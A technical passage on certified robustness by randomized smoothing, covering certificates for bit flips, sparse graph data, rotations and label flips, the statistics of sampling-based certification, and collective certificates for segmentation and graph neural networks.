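| 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise does best when the vote is divided, and Laplace noise does best when it is nearly unanimous. The uniform radius cannot exceed the half-width of the box, here 1.73, but a wider box raises this limit. This seems worthwhile in practice. On ImageNet, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reports 49 per cent certified accuracy with uniform noise at an ℓ₁ radius of 1.0, compared with 40 per cent for the best earlier result, which used Laplace noise. At a radius of 4.0, the figures were 25 and 14 per cent.

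### Weighted counts from flipped bits

Many inputs are lists of bits. A graph, for example, has one bit for each pair of nodes, equal to 1 if an edge connects them. The natural noise for such data flips each bit d with probability θ_d, and the natural attack flips a limited number of bits.

The exact worst-case calculation is easy if every bit has the same flip probability, because the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy then depends only on how many of the attacked bits the noise has flipped, which leaves few cases to sort. With θ = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.95, this calculation certifies the prediction against four flipped bits. Unequal probabilities create many more cases. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the running time of existing methods grows exponentially with the number of distinct values of θ_d, which makes them unsuitable for noise that varies across the input.

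Variance-constrained certification uses scores instead of votes. The base model gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average score. Let μ be the mean score of the winning label y over noisy copies of x, and let ζ be the variance of that score. If the mean score of y at x' is still above one half, no other label can have a higher one.

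To bound the mean score at x', we again use the likelihood ratio L(z), now with probabilities in place of densities. The mean score at x' differs from μ by the average, over the noise around x, of (L − 1) times (score − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference can't exceed the standard deviation of L multiplied by that of the score. Since L has mean 1 around x, its variance is ρ − 1, where ρ is the average of L² around x. Hence

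mean score at x' ≥ μ − √( ζ(ρ − 1) )

and the right-hand side is above one half whenever

ρ < 1 + (μ − ½)² / ζ

Schuchardt and colleagues reach the same bound by minimising the mean at x' over all functions with mean at least μ and variance at most ζ at x. They let these functions take values outside 0 to 1, which makes the bound simpler but more conservative.

For independent bit flips, ρ is a product with one factor per bit. A bit on which x and x' agree contributes a factor of 1. If they differ, the original value of the bit has probability 1 − θ_d around x and θ_d around x', and the opposite value has these probabilities the other way round. The factor is therefore (1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the certificate fits the interface with p = 0 and

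w_d = ln( (1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d) )

η = ln( 1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ )

Suppose the mean score is 0.9 and its variance is 0.02. Then η = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. At a flip probability of θ = 0.1, each altered bit has a weight of 2.09, so the certificate covers one flip. At θ = 0.3 the weight is 0.57, so the certificate covers three flips, provided the mean and variance stay the same under the stronger noise. At θ = 0.5 the weight is zero, because the noisy bit is completely random and the attacker can't influence it. If some bits have θ = 0.1 and others θ = 0.3, the combined weight of one flip of each kind exceeds the threshold η.

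The theorem in the paper's main text omits the square on (μ − ½), although the proof and the result for bit flips include it. Since μ − ½ is at most one half, omitting the square makes the threshold too large. In the example, the threshold would become ln 21, and at θ = 0.3 the certificate would appear to cover five flips, even though the bound guarantees a mean score of only 0.33 at that point.

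The method works well only when the variance is small. If the base model gives only scores of 0 and 1, the mean is the vote share q, and the variance q(1 − q) is as large as it can be. At q = 0.95 and θ = 0.3, the variance-constrained certificate covers two flips, half as many as the exact calculation. If the scores barely change from one noisy copy to the next, even a modest mean can support a large guarantee.

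The same trade-off appears with Gaussian noise. Variance-constrained certification then gives an ellipsoid of the same shape as *ANCER*'s but with a different threshold. With a vote share of 0.9, *ANCER*'s threshold is 1.64. With a mean score of 0.9, the variance-constrained threshold is 2.20 if the variance is 0.02, but only 1.02 if it is 0.09, the largest variance possible with that mean. Schuchardt and colleagues likewise find that *ANCER* is stronger when nearly every noisy copy gets the right label, while the variance-constrained certificate can be stronger when some copies get the wrong label but the others get the right one with high confidence.

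### Separate budgets for added and deleted bits

Flipping every bit with the same probability works badly on sparse data, in which most bits are 0. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2810 nodes and an average of six edges per node. Flipping each possible edge with a probability of only 0.01 would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, which would far outnumber the original ones.

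Sparsity-aware smoothing deletes a 1 with probability θ₋ and changes a 0 to a 1 with probability θ₊. A large θ₋ and a small θ₊ give strong noise while keeping the graph sparse. The attacker also has separate budgets for adding and deleting bits.

The exact calculation remains manageable because only the altered bits affect the likelihood ratio. If the attacker adds *a* bits and deletes *b*, the ratio depends only on how many of these *a* + *b* bits the noise has flipped. This leaves *a* + *b* + 1 cases, however large the input. In earlier exact methods, the number of cases grew with the square of the input size, so a graph with *n* nodes, which has *n*² possible edges, could need as many as *n*⁴ cases.

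Suppose θ₊ = 0.01, θ₋ = 0.6 and the vote share is 0.9. The prediction is then certified against three deletions, one addition, or one deletion together with one addition. It is not certified against four deletions, two additions, or two deletions together with one addition. Additions are harder to certify against because the noise rarely produces them. A 1 that the attacker adds survives in 40 per cent of the noisy copies of x', but the noise puts a 1 there in only 1 per cent of the copies of x, so the two sets of copies are easy to tell apart.

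A single budget for all flips would hide this difference. A certificate against any two flips must cover two deletions, two additions, and one of each. Certification fails for two additions, so the prediction has a certified radius of one flip, even though it can withstand three deletions.

Variance-constrained certification also works with sparsity-aware noise, where it weights added and deleted bits differently. With the same flip probabilities, an addition has a weight of 2.80 and a deletion 0.49. Schuchardt and colleagues say that this certificate doesn't comply with their interface, which has one weight per coordinate. But each bit of a given x can change in only one way, so using the addition weight wherever x has a 0 and the deletion weight wherever it has a 1 would give H the required form. An attacker with separate budgets for additions and deletions is harder to fit in, because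 the interface has a single total budget. Schuchardt and colleagues handle this case by giving their optimiser a separate limit for each kind of change.

The exact certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues raises a different problem, because the combinations of additions and deletions that it covers need not follow any linear rule. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe such a set by its boundary. They consider graphs whose nodes carry binary attributes, so there are four budgets, for added and deleted attributes and for added and deleted edges. They assume that a prediction certified for some combination of budgets is also certified for every smaller one. It is then enough to list the smallest combinations that the certificate fails to cover, which form a Pareto front. (No combination on the list is at least as large as another in every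 budget.)

In the example above, the front consists of three combinations: two additions alone, one addition with two deletions, and four deletions alone. The certificate covers any combination unless it has at least as many additions and at least as many deletions as one of these three. If only one kind of change is possible, the front is a single number, the smallest count that the certificate doesn't cover. Finding the front requires evaluating the base certificate at many combinations, but after that each check needs only a few comparisons.

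A Pareto front can describe a set with any staircase-shaped boundary, which weights can't. But it records only how many changes of each kind the attacker makes, so every deleted edge counts the same. Weights can express that a prediction depends heavily on one part of the input and only slightly on another.

### Altered entities, transformations and training labels

Real attackers often control only a few parts of an input, such as some of the accounts in a social network. *Collective Robustness Certificates* includes this restriction by limiting the number of nodes the attacker may alter, which shrinks the attacker's set but leaves H unchanged. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* builds the restriction into the noise instead. It treats an input as a collection of entities, such as pixels or nodes, and adds noise only to a random selection of them. The other entities stay intact, so the base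 classifier can stay accurate even when the noise is strong.

The certificate follows from the same kind of overlap argument as before. Suppose the noise selects each entity independently with probability s, and the attacker alters r entities. With probability sʳ the noise covers all of them. Otherwise at least one altered entity appears without noise, and the worst classifier can use it to tell x from x'. We therefore have to give up these copies entirely and apply the Gaussian calculation to the rest. The prediction is safe if

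sʳ · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (q − 1 + sʳ) / sʳ ) − ‖x' − x‖₂ / σ ) > ½

With s = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99, the attacker can move a single entity by up to 1.07 without changing the prediction. If the attacker alters three entities, the guarantee holds only when the total ℓ₂ change is below 0.86, and with six it must be below 0.26. With seven there is no guarantee, because the noise covers all seven less than half the time. The permitted distance depends on the number of altered entities, so no fixed weights and threshold can describe H exactly.

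For other attacks, distance in the input is the wrong measure. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixels, and a pixel-space ball large enough to contain the rotated image would be far larger than smoothing can certify. Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the angle instead. If rotating an image twice is the same as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles, the angle behaves like a one-dimensional input, and the standard theorem guarantees the prediction for every rotation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(q). With σ = 10 degrees and a vote share of 0.9, this is 12.8 degrees in either direction. H is then an interval of angles, which forms a thin curve through x in pixel space.

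Digital images don't quite satisfy the assumption. The software interpolates new pixel values after each rotation, so two small rotations give a slightly different image from one large one. Fischer and colleagues bound this interpolation error and add a second layer of smoothing, with noise on the pixels, to account for it.

The guarantee can also cover changes to the training labels. An attacker may flip some of these labels so that the trained model misclassifies a particular image. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) treats the list of training labels as the input, and the whole process of training a model and classifying one test image as the base classifier. The noise flips training labels at random, and H is a set of altered label lists. If the labels are binary, the calculation is the same as for bits. With a flip probability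 of 0.3 and a vote share of 0.95, the prediction for the test image stays the same when any four training labels are flipped.

A naive implementation would train a new model for every noisy copy of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear model on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote share mathematically without training on any noisy labels.

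## How reliable is a certificate computed by sampling?

The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(q), depends on the vote share q, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Instead, one estimates q by drawing a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counting the votes. If the estimate is too high, the radius is too large and the certificate may be false.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an input in two stages. They first run g on noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and take the most common label y as a guess at the winner. Then they run g on n = 100,000 fresh copies, count the number k that receive y, and calculate a lower bound on q from k and n. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns y with the radius the formula gives for that bound. Otherwise it abstains.

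The second stage needs fresh copies because a label that leads in one sample may lead only by chance. A wrong guess in the first stage does little harm, because a label that isn't the true winner has a share of at most one half. Its lower bound will therefore rarely exceed one half, and the procedure will almost always abstain.

The lower bound comes from a method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the share at which a count of k or more would have probability α. With any smaller share, a count that high would be less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true q with probability at most α, for any q and n. The usual choice is α = 0.001.

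Suppose that σ = 0.5 and 90 per cent of the sampled copies receive y. If q were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. Sampling gives less:

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on q | Certified radius | Radius if all n copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

For this input, going beyond 10,000 copies gains very little. More copies mainly help when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so no input can get a radius above

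σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

even if g returns y everywhere and the true radius is infinite. At α = 0.001 this cap is 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and only 4.3σ for a million. In the plots of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero at the cap.

Cohen and colleagues round the cap for 100,000 copies to 4σ, although reaching 4σ would take about 218,000. The difference matters for their ImageNet results, which list a certified accuracy of 19 per cent at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, no radius above 1.91 can be certified at that noise level, so the entry looks like a mistake. The 19 per cent probably belongs to their classifier with σ = 1.0, which has a standard accuracy of 44 per cent, not the 57 per cent listed beside the entry.

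### What holds with probability 1 − α

The probability is over the noise drawn during certification. Over many certifications of the same input with new noise, at most a fraction α would return a radius within which f changes its label. A finished certificate is either true or false, and the output doesn't show which. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 produces at most 10 false certificates on average.

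Abstentions count as successes here, so the error rate among issued certificates can exceed α. In an extreme case, g's votes split evenly between two labels on each of 1000 inputs. The procedure then abstains on almost all of them and issues about one certificate, with a radius that the true vote share doesn't support.

Reducing α lowers the cap on the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α.

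### Abstention in use

A deployed classifier only has to return the label, which takes far fewer copies. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues compares the two most common labels and abstains unless their counts differ by more than chance would plausibly produce if both were equally likely. With α = 0.001 and only two labels appearing, the more common one must occur at least 67 times in 100 copies, or about 5,170 times in 10,000. The procedure returns a label other than f(x) with probability at most α.

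On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the sampled version of f abstained on 12 per cent of inputs with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. These rates are for ordinary photographs. An attacker can look for an altered input within the certified radius where y gets just over half the votes. The certificate is still true there because f returns y, but the sampled version will usually abstain.

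Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which y keeps a clear lead. This radius follows from the formula for the worst classifier's share. To keep y's share above 0.6, one subtracts Φ⁻¹(0.6) from Φ⁻¹(q) before multiplying by σ. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51. Within this smaller radius, a prediction from 1000 copies would abstain only about once in a thousand attempts.

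### Many certificates from the same votes

A segmentation model makes one prediction per pixel, and each pixel's certificate can be false with probability up to α. With 50,000 pixels and α = 0.001, up to 50 certificates may be false on average, so we can't trust them all to hold at once.

The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which computes each of N certificates at level α/N. The probability that at least one of them fails is then at most N times α/N, which is α. The certificates needn't be independent, so all pixels can share the same noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, correcting for 50,000 predictions lowers the cap on the certified radius from 3.2σ to 2.9σ. With only 100 copies, the cap falls from 1.5σ to 1.0σ. This is a serious loss for large segmentation networks, which are slow to run on many copies.

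Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) point out a second difficulty in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. A single unstable pixel prevents certification of the segmentation as a whole. Their algorithm, SegCertify, abstains on such pixels and certifies the rest. It fixes a threshold τ in advance and tests, for each pixel, whether the share of the guessed label is above τ. Every pixel that passes gets the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). At τ = 0.75 the radius is 0.67σ, even for a pixel on which all noisy copies agree.

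By their theorem, a model that abstains below τ returns the same label for a pixel throughout this radius. The proof shows only that the model never returns a different label there, since it may still abstain. For example, a pixel with a share of 0.76 at x may have little more than 0.5 at the edge of the ball, where a model with τ = 0.75 would abstain.

SegCertify can use Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. The p-value of a pixel is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true share were only τ. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. SegCertify abstains on that pixel and all later ones.

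The procedure can relax the level because only pixels whose true share is at most τ can pass wrongly. Suppose there are m of them. Before any of them passes, at most N − m other pixels have passed, so the level has risen to at most α/m. The probability that at least one of the m pixels has a p-value that low is at most m times α/m, which is α.

With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone would pass with 89 agreeing votes. Bonferroni's correction for 50,000 pixels raises this to 96. Holm's correction lowers it to 95, but only once fewer than about 8,500 pixels remain, so it gains almost nothing in this setting.

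Fischer and colleagues report that their method, SegCertify, reaches up to 88 per cent certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 55 per cent on the more varied Pascal Context. However, it leaves many pixels unlabelled. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that, in tests on 200 Pascal Context images, SegCertify abstained on 20 per cent of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and on 59 per cent at 0.82. Using coarser classes for unstable pixels reduced abstentions at the smaller radius to 16 per cent.

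### Holm's levels do not give joint bounds

Combining certificates with different thresholds η requires a separate lower bound on each vote share, not just a yes-or-no answer. If we rank the D outputs by their votes and compute Clopper–Pearson bounds at levels α/D, α/(D − 1), …, α/1, the bounds do not all hold together with probability 1 − α. This procedure may seem to follow from Holm's correction, which Schuchardt and colleagues describe as a way to tighten SegCertify's Monte Carlo estimates.

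Two independent outputs are enough to show this. If their vote shares lie far apart, the same output almost always ranks first. Its bound is then too high with probability up to α/2, and the other's with probability up to α. The probability that at least one bound is too high is

1 − (1 − α/2)(1 − α) = 1.5α − α²/2

which is almost 1.5α. With more outputs, the corresponding sum is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/D). For 50,000 outputs this is 11.4α, or about 1.1 per cent at α = 0.001, and independent outputs come close to it if there are enough copies to keep the ranking fixed.

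Holm's argument doesn't work here because it relies on a threshold fixed in advance. A pixel whose true share is above τ can't pass wrongly, so the procedure no longer has to allow for an error for that pixel. But a lower bound can be too high for any output, however large its share, so every output stays in the count.

Bonferroni's correction remains valid for bounds, and it reduces the certified radius only slightly if there are enough copies. When 90 per cent of 10,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, correcting for 50,000 outputs reduces the radius from 0.61 to 0.59.

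### Rounding errors

The proof treats inputs and noise as real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose the input is a single 32-bit floating-point number and σ = 1. Such numbers are closer together near zero. Every noisy copy of x = 1 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, while about a quarter of the noisy copies of x' = 0 fall between these multiples.

Suppose g returns "cat" if the copy is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ and larger than −0.1, and "dog" otherwise. At x = 1, "cat" gets 86 per cent of the votes, so the formula certifies a radius of 1.1. But at x' = 0, which is a distance of 1 away, "cat" gets 37 per cent, so f returns "dog". The certificate is therefore false, and drawing more samples would not reveal the error.

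The smoothing guarantee is supposed to hold for every g, including one that bases its label on the last digits of a pixel value, though a trained network is unlikely to do this. Jin and colleagues have built attacks that exploit rounding errors in certified classifiers, and Voráček and Hein have proposed a fix for randomized smoothing. In the example above, rounding every noisy copy to a coarser grid before passing it to g would solve the problem.

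### Strength and cost today

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model first removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, evaluated such a classifier, designed by Carlini and colleagues, at several noise levels. The table gives its best certified accuracy at each radius, beside results for networks trained with plain noise:

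| Dataset and ℓ₂ radius | Plain noise training | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 41.4% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 21.8% | 28.6% |

The plain-noise figures for ImageNet come from Cohen and colleagues, who used 500 test images, so each has a standard error of up to about 2 points. Those for CIFAR-10 come from a rerun by Lin and colleagues at σ = 0.5 only, which may understate how well plain noise does at the smaller radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies where the others used 100,000, which lowered the cap on the radius they could certify. At σ = 0.5 their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 11.2 per cent at radius 1.5 but zero at radius 1.75, because 1.75 is above the cap for 10,000 copies, though below the cap for 100,000.

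Certification is still slow on faster hardware because the base classifiers have grown. In 2019, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for 10,000 copies on a much newer graphics card. Each copy passes through a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

Better statistics can reduce the number of samples needed. A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the sample size n is fixed beforehand. If someone keeps drawing copies until the bound looks good enough, each check is another chance to be wrong, and the error rate rises above α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences, bounds that hold for every sample size at once, so sampling can stop early.

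One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets, at fair odds, against the claim that q is at most some value. If the claim is true, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the initial stake is at most α, so one can reject the claim as soon as the money reaches that amount. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, such a betting method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. With networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the standard procedure's at every radius.

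### Replacing the votes with a model of them

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing never runs g on noisy copies. They report 85.4 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius zero and 75.2 per cent at radius 1.0, in 0.7 seconds per image and without training on noise. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the method took 1.4 seconds, compared with 691 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same task.

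The method runs the network once on the clean input and computes how its internal features respond to small changes in that input. Assuming the features change linearly with the noise, it approximates the label scores by a Gaussian. It then replaces this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often y has the highest probability, and inserts the Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual formula.

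The bound therefore controls the error in sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the actual votes of g. The linear approximation requires small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, far more than any of the certified radii. The step to the Dirichlet distribution also requires the scores to vary little.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that these assumptions fail badly. For a network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 real noisy copies, ordinary smoothing certified the correct label on only 8.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, even at radius zero. They report that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.0 on 75.2 per cent, which requires a vote share of at least 0.977. If both figures refer to the same network and test images, then on at least two thirds of the images the method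 puts the vote share at 0.977 or higher when a direct count couldn't show that it exceeded one half, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

The theorem also doesn't prove the radius for a classifier defined by the Dirichlet distribution instead of the votes. The radius formula applies to the average of one fixed function over noise, but this method builds a new approximation at every input, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that approximation changes between x and x'.

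A sound version would have to bound the approximation error and subtract it from the vote share. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Dirichlet distribution and the one derived from the Gaussian, but it leaves out the error of the linear approximation and contains a constant that they don't evaluate. Even with a divergence of 0.02, a claimed share of 0.977 could really be only 0.942, which would reduce a claimed radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 to about 0.78.

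## How many predictions survive one shared attack?

A collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many labels stay the same when an attacker alters the input they share. It is useful for segmentation models and for graph neural networks, which may assign a subject to every paper in a citation network. The attacker has one perturbation budget for all the labels, so any part of it used on the top left corner of an image is no longer available for the bottom right.

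The certificate guarantees how many labels survive an attack but doesn't identify which ones. If at least 80 of 100 labels survive, the attacker can still choose which 20 to target, so a particular label is guaranteed to survive only if its own base certificate covers the whole attack. The defender can restrict the count to the labels that matter most, such as those on a pedestrian, or to the labels that are correct. Counting only correct labels gives a guaranteed minimum number that stay correct under attack.

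### From the true count to the naive count

Suppose the smoothed classifier returns the labels y₁, y₂ and so on for the input x, and let Hₙ be the guaranteed set of the nth label. We write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In their work on localized smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues relate three counts, where each minimum runs over all x' in B(x):

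min Σₙ 1[ fₙ(x') = yₙ ] ≥ min Σₙ 1[ x' ∈ Hₙ ] ≥ Σₙ min 1[ x' ∈ Hₙ ]

The left-hand side is the number of labels that survive the worst attack. By the definition of a base certificate, the nth label stays the same whenever x' lies in Hₙ. The middle sum is therefore at most the sum on the left for every x', which gives the first inequality. On the right, the minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker can choose a different x' for each label. This can lower the result but never raise it.

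The right-hand side is the naive count, the number of labels whose guaranteed set contains the whole perturbation model. SegCertify, for example, counts pixels this way. The middle term is a better bound because it requires the attacker to use the same altered input for all predictions.

Even the middle term may be well below the true count. The sets Hₙ are usually too small, and they don't show when two labels can't be flipped by the same attack. For example, one label might flip only if the image gets brighter and another only if it gets darker, so no single image flips both. But an image can still lie outside both guaranteed sets, and the middle term then counts both labels as lost.

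### Why equal balls gain nothing

If every label receives the same Gaussian noise, each Hₙ is a ball around x with its own radius. Any image x' that the attacker picks at distance ε from x lies outside every ball of radius ε or less, so one image escapes as many certificates as a separate image for each label would. The middle term therefore equals the naive count.

The same happens with ellipsoids if all labels use the same noise. The sets then differ only in the threshold η, so putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight is the best attack on every certificate at once.

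No other method could guarantee more predictions from these vote shares alone. For each label whose radius is below ε, the worst-case half-space would flip the label at x'. A model's outputs are separate functions, so one model could contain all of these half-spaces, and all of those labels would flip at x'.

A stronger guarantee therefore requires knowing which parts of the input affect each label. This information can come from the model's architecture or from noise chosen separately for each output.

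### The collective program

With certificates in the common form, finding the middle term becomes an optimisation problem. As before, b_d is the part of the budget that the attacker spends on coordinate d. Label n has the weights wₙ_d and the threshold ηₙ, and an indicator tₙ equals 1 if its certificate still holds. Schuchardt and colleagues solve

minimise Σₙ tₙ

subject to Σ_d wₙ_d · b_d ≥ (1 − tₙ) · ηₙ for every n

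Σ_d b_d ≤ εᵖ, b_d ≥ 0, tₙ ∈ {0, 1}

The first constraint allows tₙ = 0 only if the attack is outside Hₙ. When tₙ = 1, the constraint's right-hand side is zero, so it always holds. Every altered input corresponds to some b, so the minimum can't exceed the middle term of the chain. The minimum may be lower than that term if some choices of b correspond to impossible inputs, such as pixels darker than black, but the bound remains valid.

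This is a mixed-integer linear program, because b can vary continuously while each tₙ must be 0 or 1. Such programs can take very long to solve. The linear relaxation lets each tₙ take any value between 0 and 1, so a certificate can be partly broken. Every solution of the original program is still allowed, so the minimum cannot rise and is still a lower bound on the number of surviving labels. Since that number is a whole number, we can round the bound up.

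For example, a classifier might predict two labels for an input of two numbers. For the first label, the noise has strength 0.5 in the first coordinate and 1.0 in the second. These strengths are swapped for the second label. The weights are (4, 1) and (1, 4). If both vote shares are 0.9, both thresholds are 1.64.

To break the first certificate alone, an ℓ₂ attacker spends everything on the first coordinate and needs 4ε² ≥ 1.64, or ε ≥ 0.64. The same budget on the second coordinate breaks the second certificate, so the naive count falls from 2 to 0 at ε = 0.64. Breaking both with one input requires

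4b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1.64 and b₁ + 4b₂ ≥ 1.64

Adding the two inequalities gives 5(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 3.28, so the attacker needs ε² ≥ 0.66, or ε ≥ 0.81, to change both labels. For ε between 0.64 and 0.81, at least one label survives, although we can't say which.

| Budget ε | Naive count | Exact program | Relaxation | Relaxation rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
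| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.70, the relaxed attacker splits the budget equally and breaks about three quarters of each certificate, which leaves a bound of 0.51. At ε = 0.60, the relaxation gives a weaker bound than the naive count because it lets the attacker partly break both certificates, although the budget is too small to fully break either one. Fixing tₙ = 1 for every label that the naive count certifies repairs this. The bound stays valid because the exact program also sets tₙ = 1 for these labels, and it can no longer fall below the naive count.

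If a solver runs out of time on the exact program, the certificate has to use the solver's bound on what any attack could achieve. It can't rely on the best attack found so far, because a better one may exist.

Two simplifications also make the program smaller. Schuchardt and colleagues give all pixels in a region the same noise, so only the total budget allocated to each region matters. Labels with the same weights and the same threshold can share one indicator, and rounding thresholds down to a few fixed values creates many such labels. Rounding down is also safe because it shrinks the guaranteed sets. In one of their segmentation experiments, each relaxed program took 1.8 seconds to solve, while running the network on the noisy copies took 70 seconds.

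How much a shared budget restricts the attacker depends on the norm. Suppose k labels depend on separate parts of the input and each has certified radius R. If the budget is a count of changes or an ℓ₁ distance, breaking all k certificates takes k times the budget needed to break one. Under ℓ₂, the squares of the changes add up, so it takes only √k times the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every part by the full amount at once, so breaking all k takes no more budget than breaking one. Accordingly, the largest gains from collective certificates have come from graphs, where the budget is a count.

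### Receptive fields in graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues published the first collective certificate in a 2021 paper on graphs. It applies to strictly local models, in which each label depends only on a limited part of the input, called its receptive field. In a message-passing graph neural network, each layer updates every node with information from its direct neighbours, so after two layers a node's label depends only on nodes at most two edges away.

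The mask ψₙ is 1 for every node in the receptive field of label n and 0 for every other node. In an attacked graph, we restore the original values everywhere outside the receptive field. This can't change label n, because it doesn't depend on those values. If the base certificate covers the partly restored graph, label n is therefore also safe on the attacked graph. So only changes inside the receptive field count against the certificate.

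Suppose the attacker can only delete node attributes, such as words from the papers in a citation network. Let b_m be the number of deletions at node m, and let pₙ be the smallest number of deletions that the base certificate for label n doesn't cover. The certificate holds as long as

Σ_m ψₙ_m · b_m < pₙ

This has the same form as before, with the mask as the weights and pₙ as the threshold. If two nodes have separate receptive fields and each certificate fails at four deletions, the attacker needs eight deletions to break both. If the fields overlap, deletions in the overlap count against both certificates, so four may be enough.

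For attacks that mix several kinds of change, the program compares the changes in each receptive field with the Pareto front of the base certificate. It is easy to add further limits on the attacker, even ones the base certificates don't support. On Cora-ML, limiting the attacker to one edge deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes at a total budget of 1000 deletions.

The exact program is tight when the base certificates come from sparsity-aware smoothing, meaning that no valid certificate based only on the vote shares and receptive fields can guarantee more surviving labels. To prove this, Schuchardt and colleagues take the program's best attack and build a model on which that attack succeeds. For each label counted as lost, they replace the base classifier with the worst classifier that has the same vote share and uses only that label's receptive field. All other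 labels keep their original classifier. The new model would have produced the same measurements, and the number of its labels that survive the attack exactly matches the program's count.

### What the graph experiments measured

For a smoothed graph convolutional network on the citation network Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable number of attribute deletions from 7.18, under the naive count, to 351.73. The method also works with certificates that don't come from smoothing, such as an earlier one that analyses the neural network itself. With that certificate, the average for attribute additions on Citeseer rose from 17.12 to 971.36, assuming the attacker can add at most 21 attributes to any one node.

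These averages don't say how many changes a typical node withstands. Let ω(r) be the share of nodes certified when the attacker can make r changes in the whole graph. The reported figure is

Σ r · ω(r) / Σ ω(r)

which is an average of budgets, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each. If every node were certified up to some budget and none beyond it, the average would be half that budget. A figure of 7.18 would then correspond to a guarantee that ends at about 14 deletions. Large budgets at which only a few nodes remain certified can raise the average considerably. Halving the share of certified nodes at every budget, on the other hand, would leave it unchanged.

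The base certificates are the same, so the individual nodes are no more robust than before. Citeseer has 2110 nodes, so 352 deletions amount to about one for every six nodes. Under the naive count, the attacker can use all 352 against each node in turn, while under the collective certificate the attacker must divide them among the nodes.

A comparison at a fixed share of nodes is easier to interpret. In an experiment on Cora-ML with attacks on both attributes and edges, the naive count certified at least half of the nodes against up to 6 attribute deletions, and the collective certificate raised this limit to 39. This 6.5-fold gain is still large, but far smaller than the nearly fiftyfold increase in the Citeseer average. Both measures count stable labels, whether or not they are correct.

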